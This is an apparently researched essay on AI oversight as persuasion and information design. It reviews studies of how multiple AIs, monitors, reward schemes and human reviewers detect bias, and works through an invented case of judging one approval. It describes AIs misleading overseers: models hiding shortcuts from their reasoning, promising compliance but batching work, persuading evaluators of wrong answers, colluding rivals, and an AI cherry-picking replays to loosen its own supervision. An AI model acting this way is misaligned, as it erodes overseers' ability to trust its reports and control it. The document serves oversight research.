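Neither AI would help the doctor on its own. The AI that favours A would say nothing, and the doctor would prescribe A to everyone and be right 60 times. The AI that favours B would recommend B for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 who need A. Each of these 80 patients would be equally likely to need A or B, and the doctor would follow the advice and again be right 60 times in total.

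When the doctor consults both AIs, exactly one of them gets the bonus for each prescription, so their payoffs per hundred patients add up to 200 plus twice the number of correct prescriptions. If either AI revealed everything, the doctor would always be right, and the AIs would get 220 and 180. If the doctor were right only 60 times, their payoffs would total 320, so at least one AI would be getting less than it could by revealing everything. The same holds for any number of correct prescriptions below 100, so the doctor is always right in equilibrium.

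Collina and colleagues generalise this argument in three results, which compare the user with someone advised by a single, perfectly aligned AI.

- If the aligned AI could always lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user of the misaligned AIs gets at most 2ε less. The user has to make perfect use of every conversation.
- A less strategic user, who honestly reports their estimates in each round and usually but not always picks the better action, still does nearly as well as possible. This requires the user's own information to matter less once they know what the AIs know. The guarantee may need very long conversations. For a yes-or-no decision, keeping the estimates within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time takes about 120 trillion rounds by the paper's formulas, though real conversations may converge much sooner.
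- If the user evaluates all the AIs first and then relies only on the best one, the 2ε guarantee needs no assumption about the information. Any AI could win the user over by behaving as an aligned one would. A company choosing a supplier is in a similar position, but its evaluation has to predict how each AI will behave in use.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different values. If developers cannot tailor their AIs to each user, the guarantee requires stronger assumptions.

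### Testing the assumption

To test whether a good combination of AIs exists, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its scores as the user's values. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the instructions, each representing an imperfectly aligned AI. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's. When the target was real viewers' average film ratings, the error was about 75% lower. Weighting all the AIs equally did worse on films than using the best one. In opinion polls, combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any single model did.

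These tests only partly support the assumption. All 100 AIs were the same model given different instructions, and in the moral test the "user" was that model too, so that test could not detect a bias that the model has but people don't. The theorems depend on the largest error across all cases, but the experiments measured average error.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small games in which a user picks one of up to six AIs. The user's payoff sometimes equalled the theoretical bound but never fell below it. In most cases, adding a second AI improved the payoff considerably.

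An example in their appendix shows that different biases are not enough to fully inform an overseer if the AIs ignore each other. Of every 90 defendants, 60 are guilty, and a judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor wants convictions, a defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. Each acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict everyone without evidence. The defence lawyer's report clears the 30 innocent defendants and 30 guilty ones, and the judge, who acquits at even odds, acquits all 60. She averages 5/3, the same as with no evidence, when full information would have given her 2. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would have revealed who was guilty.

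### AIs that check each other

Bergemann and colleagues create rivalry through rewards that the overseer sets. One of their methods scores each AI's report against another AI's. In their example, adapted here to code review, two AIs inspect a change that is equally likely to be good or bad. Neither finds a fault if the change is good, and exactly one does if it is bad. Both AIs want the change approved.

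An AI that finds a fault knows that the other found none, while an AI that finds no fault thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other also found none. The following scores use this difference.

| The AI's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other AI is honest, an AI that found a fault expects a score of 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. An AI that found no fault expects 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing one. Honesty scores 2/9 higher in both cases. If approval is worth 1 to each AI, multiplying the scores by more than 4.5 makes honesty the better choice.

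The overseer has to know what each kind of AI believes about the others, and these beliefs have to differ between kinds. The AIs also must not coordinate. If both always reported no fault, the engineer would approve everything and each AI would score 7/9, while honest reporting would score 2/3 on average. Either AI could do better by breaking the agreement, but copies of one model might keep to it.

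Bergemann and colleagues also show that if two AIs have opposite biases and the overseer knows how those biases are related, rewards based on the gap between the AIs' actions can bring both actions arbitrarily close to the right one.

In another of their examples, a weak AI monitors a stronger one. The strong AI knows a project's right budget, between 0 and 1, and wants to spend b more than that. The monitor doesn't know the right budget but can detect b, perhaps from the strong AI's written reasoning. If the monitor is also biased and wants to spend 0.1 more than is right, the overseer's average squared error depends on how much power the monitor has.

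| What the monitor can do | Strong AI unbiased | Strong AI has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the strong AI's choice or impose a budget of 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Limit the budgets the strong AI can choose | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the strong AI's rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A monitor that sets the rewards replaces the strong AI's bias with its own. This is worthwhile if the chance that the strong AI has the 0.3 bias is above about 12%. If that chance is below about 9%, the overseer should limit the monitor to approving or refusing.

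The overseer can also limit the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, each designed to cancel a particular bias. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the strong AI will sometimes choose an absurd budget, which the monitor wants to avoid. When the monitor's own bias is at most 0.1, the risk of a budget of 1.6 is enough to make it choose the right schedule. But an honest monitor can still pick the wrong schedule by mistake, and if it underestimates b by 0.05, one project in twenty gets a budget of 1.6.

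### Where rivalry fails

If both AIs in the payment example want approvals, the same lenient test is best for both, and neither has a reason to reveal more. Weights also cannot remove a bias that all the AIs share, because that bias appears in every weighted sum.

Collina and colleagues suggest that training errors might average out across many AIs. For a yes-or-no decision with two states, by their formula, it would take 254 AIs to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula assumes that errors are independent and average zero, but evidence from current models suggests that errors are often shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some answers may have been in the training data. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that, across ten model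 families, training after pretraining makes models agree more about job applicants and is associated with fewer callbacks for older applicants. These shared errors of judgment do not prove that the models share aims, but competition between AIs cannot correct a mistake they all make.

Competition can also give the AIs the same bias. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) finds that training models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media improved their performance but increased misaligned behaviour. Overseers who reward whichever AI they find most convincing may have the same effect.

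AIs with opposed aims may still make a deal. Suppose the AI that proposes payment changes gains 3 from each approval, and its critic gains 1 from each refusal. If the critic stays silent, approvals rise from 40 to 53.3 per hundred, so the proposer gains 40 and the critic loses 13.3. The proposer could compensate the critic, perhaps by criticizing the critic's own proposals less harshly, and the engineer's gain would fall from 40 to zero. The doctor's AIs have no such deal to make, because their total payoff is highest when the doctor is always right. Apparent rivals may also have the same owner. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market in which one party floods buyers with deceptive listings under several coordinated identities.

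Finally, the AIs may never reach the equilibrium the theory describes. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that even with two senders, finding one sender's best reply to the other is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general. They therefore trained neural networks to look for policies that no sender could improve by a small change. In randomly generated games, these policies typically gave the senders higher payoffs than full disclosure did. AIs that learn by small adjustments could settle on such policies and tell the overseer less.

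This damages Collina and colleagues' results less than it might seem, because their proof requires only that no AI would gain by switching to the policy of a perfectly aligned AI, not that every AI find its best reply. Where that policy is to reveal everything, it is easy to describe, but an AI would still have to try it during training.

### Signs of a shared bias

Agreement between AIs doesn't reveal whether they share a bias, because they may agree on the truth. To find out, the overseer needs cases with known answers. Suppose two AIs review 100 changes that the engineer overseeing them knows are bad, and each misses 20. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 4 of the same changes. Assuming good changes always pass, one AI's approval multiplies the odds that a change is good by 5. Approval by both multiplies the odds by 25 if their errors are independent, but only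 by about 6 if they miss 16 of the same changes, so in that case the second AI adds little.

Some faults are hard to find, so the overseer should also check whether the AIs err in the same direction more than the difficulty of the cases would explain. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) does this for four models' judgments about 300 writing systems, comparing each model's errors with those predicted from the known frequency of each feature. The deviations in false positives correlated at 0.86 to 0.95 between pairs of models. This points to a common source, such as training data, because biases specific to each model would have differed.

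In ordinary use, the overseer can keep a record of failures that no AI warned about. In the payment example, there would be no such failures if the two AIs were true rivals. If both wanted approvals, one approved change in four would turn out bad without a warning from either. The overseer could bring in an AI from a different developer and reward it only for faults that later prove real. If the new AI finds many faults that the others never mentioned, the others probably shared a blind spot or a reason to keep quiet. If it finds none and changes still fail, it may have the same bias.

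## Whether people and AI models behave as the theory says

The calculations so far assume that overseers update by Bayes' rule, know what the AI wants, and know how likely it is to depart from the policy it announced. They also assume that the AI chooses the strategy that best gets it what it wants. Economists have tested such assumptions on people since the late 1980s. Researchers now test them on language models too, and have measured how well AI persuades people.

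### People who know the sender's credibility

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) turned the prosecutor's problem into a laboratory game. A computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The prior for red is one third, and the threshold for guessing red is one half. The sender first announces a policy, then sees the ball and can secretly choose a different message. The sender's credibility is the probability that the message comes from the announced policy, and the receiver knows this probability.

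In a 2019 working paper, Fréchette and colleagues report results for 384 students, who played 25 rounds with changing partners and learned the outcome after each. Senders could say anything in half the sessions, while in the rest they could withhold the ball's colour but not misstate it. The table shows how much the messages revealed in the last ten rounds, measured by the correlation between the colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make.

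| Credibility | Senders could lie: predicted | Observed | Senders could only withhold: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

When senders could lie, credibility had the kind of effect the theory predicts. The formula that gave a critical credibility of 0.78 for the payment engineer gives 0.5 here, and Fréchette and colleagues derive the same threshold in their own model. Messages were useless at a credibility of 0.2. At 0.8, the policies senders announced had a correlation of 0.43, but the messages they chose after seeing the ball had a correlation of only 0.02.

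Receivers took credibility into account. At full credibility, they guessed red much more often when the announced policy made red likely, but at a credibility of 0.2, the announced policy hardly affected their guesses.

The receivers' reasoning was still far from Bayesian. Most guessed red once the evidence passed a threshold, but the threshold varied from person to person. At full credibility, when senders could lie, a Bayesian receiver would have achieved a correlation of 0.34, but the real receivers achieved only 0.22.

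The theory also predicts that a fully credible sender reveals the same amount of information whether or not it can lie. In the experiment, senders who could withhold information but not lie revealed more than twice as much as those who could lie. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had no power to commit. Such a sender reveals everything when it cannot lie and always says "red" when it can. This gives an overseer a reason to demand unforgeable evidence even from an AI with a binding policy, although a capable AI may not make the students' mistake.

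### What people make of silence

In the safety grades example, suspicion of silence was enough to make the AI reveal almost every grade. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple disclosure game. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

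If an overseer takes silence to mean the average grade of 2.5, an AI whose plan is a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent, and the overseer overestimates the plans it stays silent about by one grade on average. Jin and colleagues found that senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient, and that their expectations were accurate on average. An AI that can predict how its overseer will react to a missing test could exploit the same leniency.

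Feedback probably explains part of the difference from the urn game. Receivers in that game saw the ball's colour after every round, and senders who could only withhold information revealed nearly everything at low credibility. Few overseers get such quick and complete feedback. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which voluntary disclosure fell short of the theory, as it did in the laboratory. They also cite experiments in which senders deliberately obscured evidence that they could not forge. An overseer who demands every test result may therefore still receive results that are hard to read.

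### People who say more than they should

Cheap-talk theory predicts that a biased sender will reveal only a broad range that contains the truth. Cai and Wang tested this in 2006 with senders who knew which of five states had occurred and could name any combination of them. As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when their interests differed more from the receiver's. But they revealed more than the theory predicts, and they sent informative messages even when it predicts none. Receivers also trusted the messages too much.

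*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) describes a similar pattern across 25 years of experiments. Senders convey less information as their interests diverge from receivers' interests, but the experiments give little support for the exact messages and actions that the theory predicts. When Minozzi and Woon let senders write freely instead of choosing from a list, senders still exaggerated and still revealed more than the theory predicts.

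Trusting a biased person therefore does less harm in practice than in theory. Participants in Cai and Wang's experiment earned about as much on average as they would have in the most informative equilibrium. But reviewers who learned this trust from dealing with people may be too lenient with an AI that takes every opportunity to mislead them.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four studies, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table compares the change in their ratings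 with the change among people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Gain in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human experts were 56 debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second study, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching had no statistically significant effect on how persuasive they were.

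The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to roughly human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The number of factual claims seems to explain most of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so this is weaker evidence than the result of slowing the AI down.

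Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three studies after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no effect on a new decision about donating.

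### From changed opinions to approvals

The 13-point rise is in agreement, not in the percentage of people who approve. The closest figure to an approval rate in these experiments is the share of people who opposed a proposal at first but supported it after the conversation. That share was 48% among those who talked to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% among those who talked to people. If a misaligned AI could win over 48% of initially opposed overseers, the likelihood ratio of approval could not exceed 1/0.48, or about 2.1. An approval could then raise the probability that the AI is aligned from 0.5 to at most 0.68.

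This is only an illustration, because the experiments did not compare aligned AIs with misaligned ones, or arguments for good plans with arguments for bad ones. Most of the policy questions had no agreed right answer, and changing one's mind after hearing new facts can be reasonable. The average gain in agreement does not prove that people failed to update by Bayes' rule, because the debaters had picked the side of each question they found easiest to argue, so participants may have heard better arguments than they expected.

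An engineer also differs from someone taking a paid survey because the engineer can run the code and loses something if the change is bad. But expertise alone may not help much, since the AI's advantage over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

The persuasive effect may fade too late to matter if the approved change goes live immediately. An engineer who is persuaded today may doubt the change next spring, after it has been live for months. When the decision can wait, reviewing the change again without the AI would show whether the approval depended on the conversation.

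The finding about volume suggests a simpler precaution. An engineer who has time to check five claims could ask the AI for the five that matter most and ignore the rest. This limit reduces the AI's influence but doesn't remove it, because the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the best-prepared debaters.

### AI models as biased advisers

Language models can also play the sender in the classic games. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the budget problem from cheap-talk theory, with biases from 0 to 0.12. Each model received the true number and its own bias, then wrote one message. The study collected 39,569 responses.

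The models announced the true number plus their bias, which neither the theory's sender nor an honest one would do. If a project needed 0.45 and the AI's payoff was highest at 0.12 above that, the AI typically announced 0.57. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the right budget exactly. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, the messages scored 0.82 at this bias, excluding one model that often ignored the required format. The theory's most informative equilibrium, which has only two ranges, scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

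Some models could produce the strategic answer when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges the theory allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the researchers gave the models an impossibly high number of ranges, Gemini sometimes still stated a correct range, but GPT-5.5 almost never did. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been following the instruction without working out the equilibrium.

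This result does not show that models are naturally frank, because vagueness would have increased their loss. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned from past messages and true numbers how to correct for the bias. Against this receiver, a model with a bias of 0.12 that disclosed everything had an average loss of 0.014, while one that used the two ranges would have had a loss of 0.050. By contrast, a model bluffed when Arghal and colleagues rewarded it for winning tasks and it could gain from overconfidence.

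### Models that persuade models

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had language models try to change other models' opinions on 475 debate claims. The receiving model stated its position on a seven-point scale. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, GPT-4o raised support by 0.62 points on average over three rounds, and DeepSeek-R1 raised it by 1.27. With a single message, the gains were only 0.06 and 0.23, respectively.

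The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama. A model with only three billion parameters still moved Mistral by 1.21 points. A company that uses one AI to review another should therefore test how easily bad arguments change the reviewer's judgments, because a model that reviews code well may still be easy to persuade.

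Cheng and You also trained the small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to how much the receiver's position changed. Its gain against Llama over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its gain against Mistral, a model it had never trained against, rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. Skill at winning one reviewer's approval can therefore carry over to another.

These results fit the theory of Bayesian persuasion only loosely, although the study presents them as a test of it. The receiving model saw arguments but no announced policy for choosing them, so the sender lacked the commitment that the theory assumes. A Bayesian receiver's beliefs should also not rise on average if its prior is correct. The average shift of more than a point suggests that the receiver made too little allowance for one-sided arguments. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge a sample of the conversations,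 who mostly found the receiver's changes of mind reasonable, but that may only mean that people and models make similar allowances for one-sided arguments.

### What the receiver can see without help

An overseer's independent knowledge limits what an AI can gain by misleading them. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) uses simple learning programs, not language models, for both the overseer (the receiver) and the AI (the sender). The receiver moves around a grid of 100 squares and earns a reward only for collecting apples. The sender sees the whole grid and recommends moves, but it may prefer diamonds. The table shows what the receiver collected per round.

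| What the sender wants | Receiver sees about 10% of the grid | Receiver sees about 50% of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 75 apples, 4 diamonds | 75 apples, 4 diamonds |
| Both, but diamonds more | 31 apples, 62 diamonds | 65 apples, 8 diamonds |
| Only diamonds | 15 apples, 69 diamonds | 57 apples, 18 diamonds |

A receiver that could see little of the grid mostly collected what served the sender's aims. When it could see half of the grid, it could reject bad advice more often, and a sender whose aims partly overlapped with the receiver's learned to give better advice. With either view, the receiver did better with a sender whose only aim was diamonds than with no sender, so useful advice is poor evidence that the adviser shares the receiver's aims.

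The same study includes a version of the prosecutor's problem in which a professor recommends students to a recruiter. One third of the students are strong, and the professor's best policy is to recommend all of them and half of the weak ones. Through trial and error over 200,000 interactions, the program playing the professor often settled on recommending all the strong students and 45% of the weak ones. A system can therefore learn a nearly optimal persuasive policy without reasoning about the receiver. But Sreenivas and Larson built commitment into the game and revealed the policy to the recruiter, so the result does not show that an AI would find or keep such a policy without those two conditions.

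### Training for approval

Training a model on human ratings is a similar process of trial and error, with the raters as receivers. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this training can teach a model to convince evaluators of wrong answers. When it does, overseers approve bad work more often, so the number of approvals rises even though the work is no better.

Training may also change what a model aims for. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one outcome while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run chose what the grader wanted more often. This is some evidence for the assumption that a heavily trained AI acts as if it wants approval, but it comes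 from one run of one model.

Attempts to correct a model can make its reports less informative. Google described such a case in October 2026. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly much less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

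*The Compliance Gap*, which treats training on human preferences as a form of Bayesian persuasion, tested whether models do what they say they will do. In its main experiment, six models were asked to open fifty files one at a time. Under the default instructions, none did so in any of 60 sessions, although most said they would. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions but processed the files in a batch every time.

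Bayesian persuasion describes this result poorly, because it requires a receiver who knows the sender's policy. A user who knew that the models nearly always promise to open the files one at a time, and never do, would ignore the promise. If the promise works, it is because the user does not know the policy. The models' words are closer to uninformative cheap talk with a receiver who is too trusting.

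The paper's evidence that training causes the gap is also indirect. The paper argues that a gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on a model's text, because models that behave differently can then earn the same reward. But a model that keeps its promises can then earn the same reward as one that breaks them, so the argument shows only that training doesn't prevent the gap. The main experiments did not compare models before and after training on human preferences.

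The models' compliance depended heavily on their circumstances. Removing the tools that let them process files in a batch raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single correction during the session restored it in all 30 sessions where the researchers tried this. Compliance also varied by task. The models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when asked to, but followed instructions to find and mask personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. These results fit the paper's explanation that raters reward visible reasons and cannot see skipped steps, but they don't prove it.

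The study also asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether a model had followed its instructions. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which it had. This shows that the raters could not identify good conduct, which is a different failure from mistaking bad conduct for good. Language models that judged the same sessions were right 40% to 53% of the time on average. A log of the model's actions was almost always enough to tell whether it had followed its instructions.

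### Which assumptions survive

The assumption that receivers are Bayesian correctly predicts the direction of effects, but not their size. People give more weight to a sender they know to be credible, and they learn less from one whose interests differ more from theirs. But they trust silence too much, have different thresholds and cannot tell how many of an AI's claims are false. The payment engineer should therefore not assume that approved changes are at least 75% likely to be good just because that is the intended threshold. The engineer can find the real figure only by checking how approved changes turned out.

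In these games, the experimenters set the sender's payoff, and receivers either knew it or had enough data to correct for it. Outside the laboratory, receivers usually don't know the sender's motives. Suppose an AI reports budgets in the way Hasani Balyani and colleagues observed, with a bias of 0.12, but its overseer thinks the bias is 0.02. The overseer will overspend by 0.10 on every project, even though the AI's reports contain all the information needed to set the right budget. Højmark and colleagues' result makes a desire for approval a sensible first guess about a heavily trained AI, but it doesn't show what else the AI might want.

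The assumption that the overseer knows how credible the sender is is the hardest one to apply to AI. Students in the urn game used the credibility figure well when the experimenters gave it to them, but nobody gives an engineer such a figure for an AI, and the text of the AI's reports is a poor basis for estimating one. The engineer can estimate it better by comparing what the AI said it did with a log the AI cannot edit, particularly on tasks where skipping a step would leave no trace in its report.

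## Judging one approval from start to finish

In this invented case, an AI maintains a company's payment software and proposes new rules for its own supervision. An engineer currently reviews every change before it goes live. The new rules would let changes of fewer than 20 lines go live without review if they pass all the tests, up to five a day per file. A panel of five engineers reads material that the AI selected, questions the AI for an hour and approves the rules. The head of security must now decide whether to put them into force.

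### What the approval should show

The panel's approval could be evidence that the rules are sound or that the AI is aligned. The head of security mainly needs to know whether the AI is aligned, because the rules would let it act unsupervised. If an aligned AI left a gap in the rules by accident, it would not exploit it, so little harm would follow. She assumes for now that a misaligned AI would leave a gap on purpose. Without the daily limit, for example, it could split one harmful change into dozens of small ones.

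She can separately check whether the panel would still agree on reflection by asking for a second vote a week later, with the AI absent.

### Who chose what the panel saw

| What the panel saw | Who chose it | What the AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-page summary | The AI wrote it | Claim anything |
| Four past reviews that delayed urgent fixes | The AI, from 3,100 on record | Leave reviews out, but not alter them |
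| A replay of the new rules on one past quarter, in which no harmful change got through | The AI picked the quarter and the build system ran the replay | Replay other quarters and leave them out |
| Answers to the panel's questions | The panel asked and the AI answered | Claim anything |

The AI would count as bound if someone had fixed the quarter and the pass mark before any replay ran. The build log rules this out because it shows the AI replayed six quarters and then picked one. If the company had fixed the quarter but the AI might have been able to edit the records, the AI would have been partly bound, and the head of security would have needed to estimate the AI's credibility.

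The past reviews and the replay are verifiable evidence that the AI could withhold, and the summary and the answers are cheap talk. The log proves that five more replays exist, so she can ask for them and assume the worst if she doesn't get them. But the panel voted without knowing about them, and the models of selective disclosure assume a receiver who takes this kind of search into account. She therefore can't use those models to calculate how easily a misaligned AI would have won this panel's approval, and has to measure it instead.

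### The prior and the threshold

Before the panel voted, the head of security wrote down her probability that the AI is aligned, λ = 0.8, based on audits of earlier models from the same developer. She also wrote down that she would put the rules into force only if this probability rose to at least 0.9, because the harm from loosening the supervision of a misaligned AI would be nine times the company's gain from loosening it for an aligned one.

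If she had waited for the vote, she might have persuaded herself that her prior had been 0.9 all along. The rules would then have gone into force because of that prior, and the panel's work would have added nothing. She also checked that the 0.8 did not rest on earlier approvals by the same engineers, because this approval would then have added less evidence.

### Estimating b

The company can measure how often this AI wins approval for rules its engineers know to be flawed, though nobody can observe how often a misaligned AI would win over this panel. The engineers write 60 sets of rules with a gap and 40 without one. The AI selects the material for each set and argues for it as well as it can. Panels from the same pool of engineers then decide whether to approve each set, with the same time limit as the real panel. They know some sets are flawed, but not which ones or how many. The sound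 sets keep the panels from refusing everything and provide an estimate of a.

Suppose the panels approve 36 of the 40 sound sets and none of the 60 flawed ones. Then a is about 0.9. If b were 5%, the chance of 60 refusals in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the head of security can be 95% confident that b is at most about 5%. A single false approval would have raised that limit to about 8%. To lower it to 1%, she would need to test about 300 flawed sets without a false approval.

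The limit is a cautious estimate of b. If every value of b was considered equally likely before the trials, its expected value after them is 1 in 62, or 1.6%. But both figures depend on the trials being independent. If the 60 flawed sets were variations on just three gaps, they would provide little more evidence than three trials, and three refusals are compatible with a b as high as 63%.

The trials also have to allow for discarded drafts. Suppose the AI submitted its first draft in each trial, but for the real proposal it wrote twelve versions, tried them on a model that imitated the panel, and submitted the most successful one. If each version had an independent 5% chance of getting flawed rules through, and the imitation was accurate, b would rise to 46%. That is probably too pessimistic, since all twelve versions would contain the same gap. Instead of guessing, the head of security can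 repeat the trials and let the AI use twelve drafts and six replays each time. Suppose she does, and the panels again approve 36 sound sets and no flawed ones.

### The posterior and what it depends on

Out of 100 AIs like this one, she expects 80 to be aligned and 72 of those to win approval. The chance that an approved AI is aligned then depends on how many of the 20 misaligned ones also win approval.

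| b | Misaligned AIs approved, out of 20 | Probability that an approved AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.78 |

With b at 0.05, the approval raises her probability that the AI is aligned from 0.80 to 0.99, above the 0.9 she needs. She could accept up to 8 misaligned AIs among the approved, since 72 aligned AIs out of 80 approved is exactly 0.9. The rules can therefore go into force if b is at most 0.4. If she had relied on the first trials and corrected their figure to 46%, b would have been too high for the rules to go into force.

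The other inputs matter much less. Doubling b weakens the evidence as much as halving a, but she could be wrong about b by a much larger factor. In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at λ = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05.

| Input | Plausible range | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.76 to 0.97 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| λ | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| b | 0.9 to 0.05 | 0.80 to 0.99 |

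The range for a comes from the sampling error on 36 approvals out of 40. If b is really 0.05, she would still be above the threshold with a prior of 0.5, so extra effort should go into testing b before refining λ.

She assumed earlier that a misaligned AI would always put a gap in its rules. Suppose instead that it would propose sound rules half the time, to build trust. The panel would approve 9 of the 10 misaligned AIs with sound rules and an average of 0.5 of the 10 with flawed rules. The probability that an approved AI is aligned would be 72/81.5, or 0.88. But fewer than 1% of the approved proposals would contain a deliberate gap. The approval would be good evidence that these rules are safe to adopt, but weak evidence about the AI, and she shouldn't rely on it when the AI next asks for more freedom.

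### What published experiments found

Several recent experiments measured how often people side with an AI that argues for a right answer and how often with one that argues for a wrong answer. These rates correspond to a and b if aligned AIs argue for right answers and misaligned AIs argue for wrong ones.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct quiz answers while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, the figures were 85% and 35%.

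Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with strong views on COVID-19 question a single AI adviser and then judge factual claims about the disease. Pooling their results shows that people ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong.

In a third experiment, high school graduates judged an AI's answers to university entrance problems that were mostly too hard for them to solve. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that a one-sided explanation led participants to accept 74% of correct answers and 58% of incorrect ones. With arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of correct answers and 47% of incorrect ones.

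Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students hold five short conversations with GPT-4.5 about reasoning questions with two possible answers. The results below cover only conversations in which the AI argued against the student's answer. In the first conversation, about a question on which students were confident, the AI changed their minds more often when it was right. In the last, about a question on which they were unsure, it changed their minds slightly more often when it was wrong, though the difference could be due to chance.

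| Setting | Sided with the AI when it was right | Sided with it when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid quiz | 89% | 46% | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning questions, confident students | 84% | 57% | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| Entrance problems, arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| COVID-19 claims | 84% | 63% | 1.3 | 0.84 |
| Entrance problems, one-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 1.3 | 0.84 |
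| Reasoning questions, unsure students | 76% | 82% | 0.9 | 0.79 |

To get from 0.8 to 0.9, the head of security needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25. None of these settings provides it.

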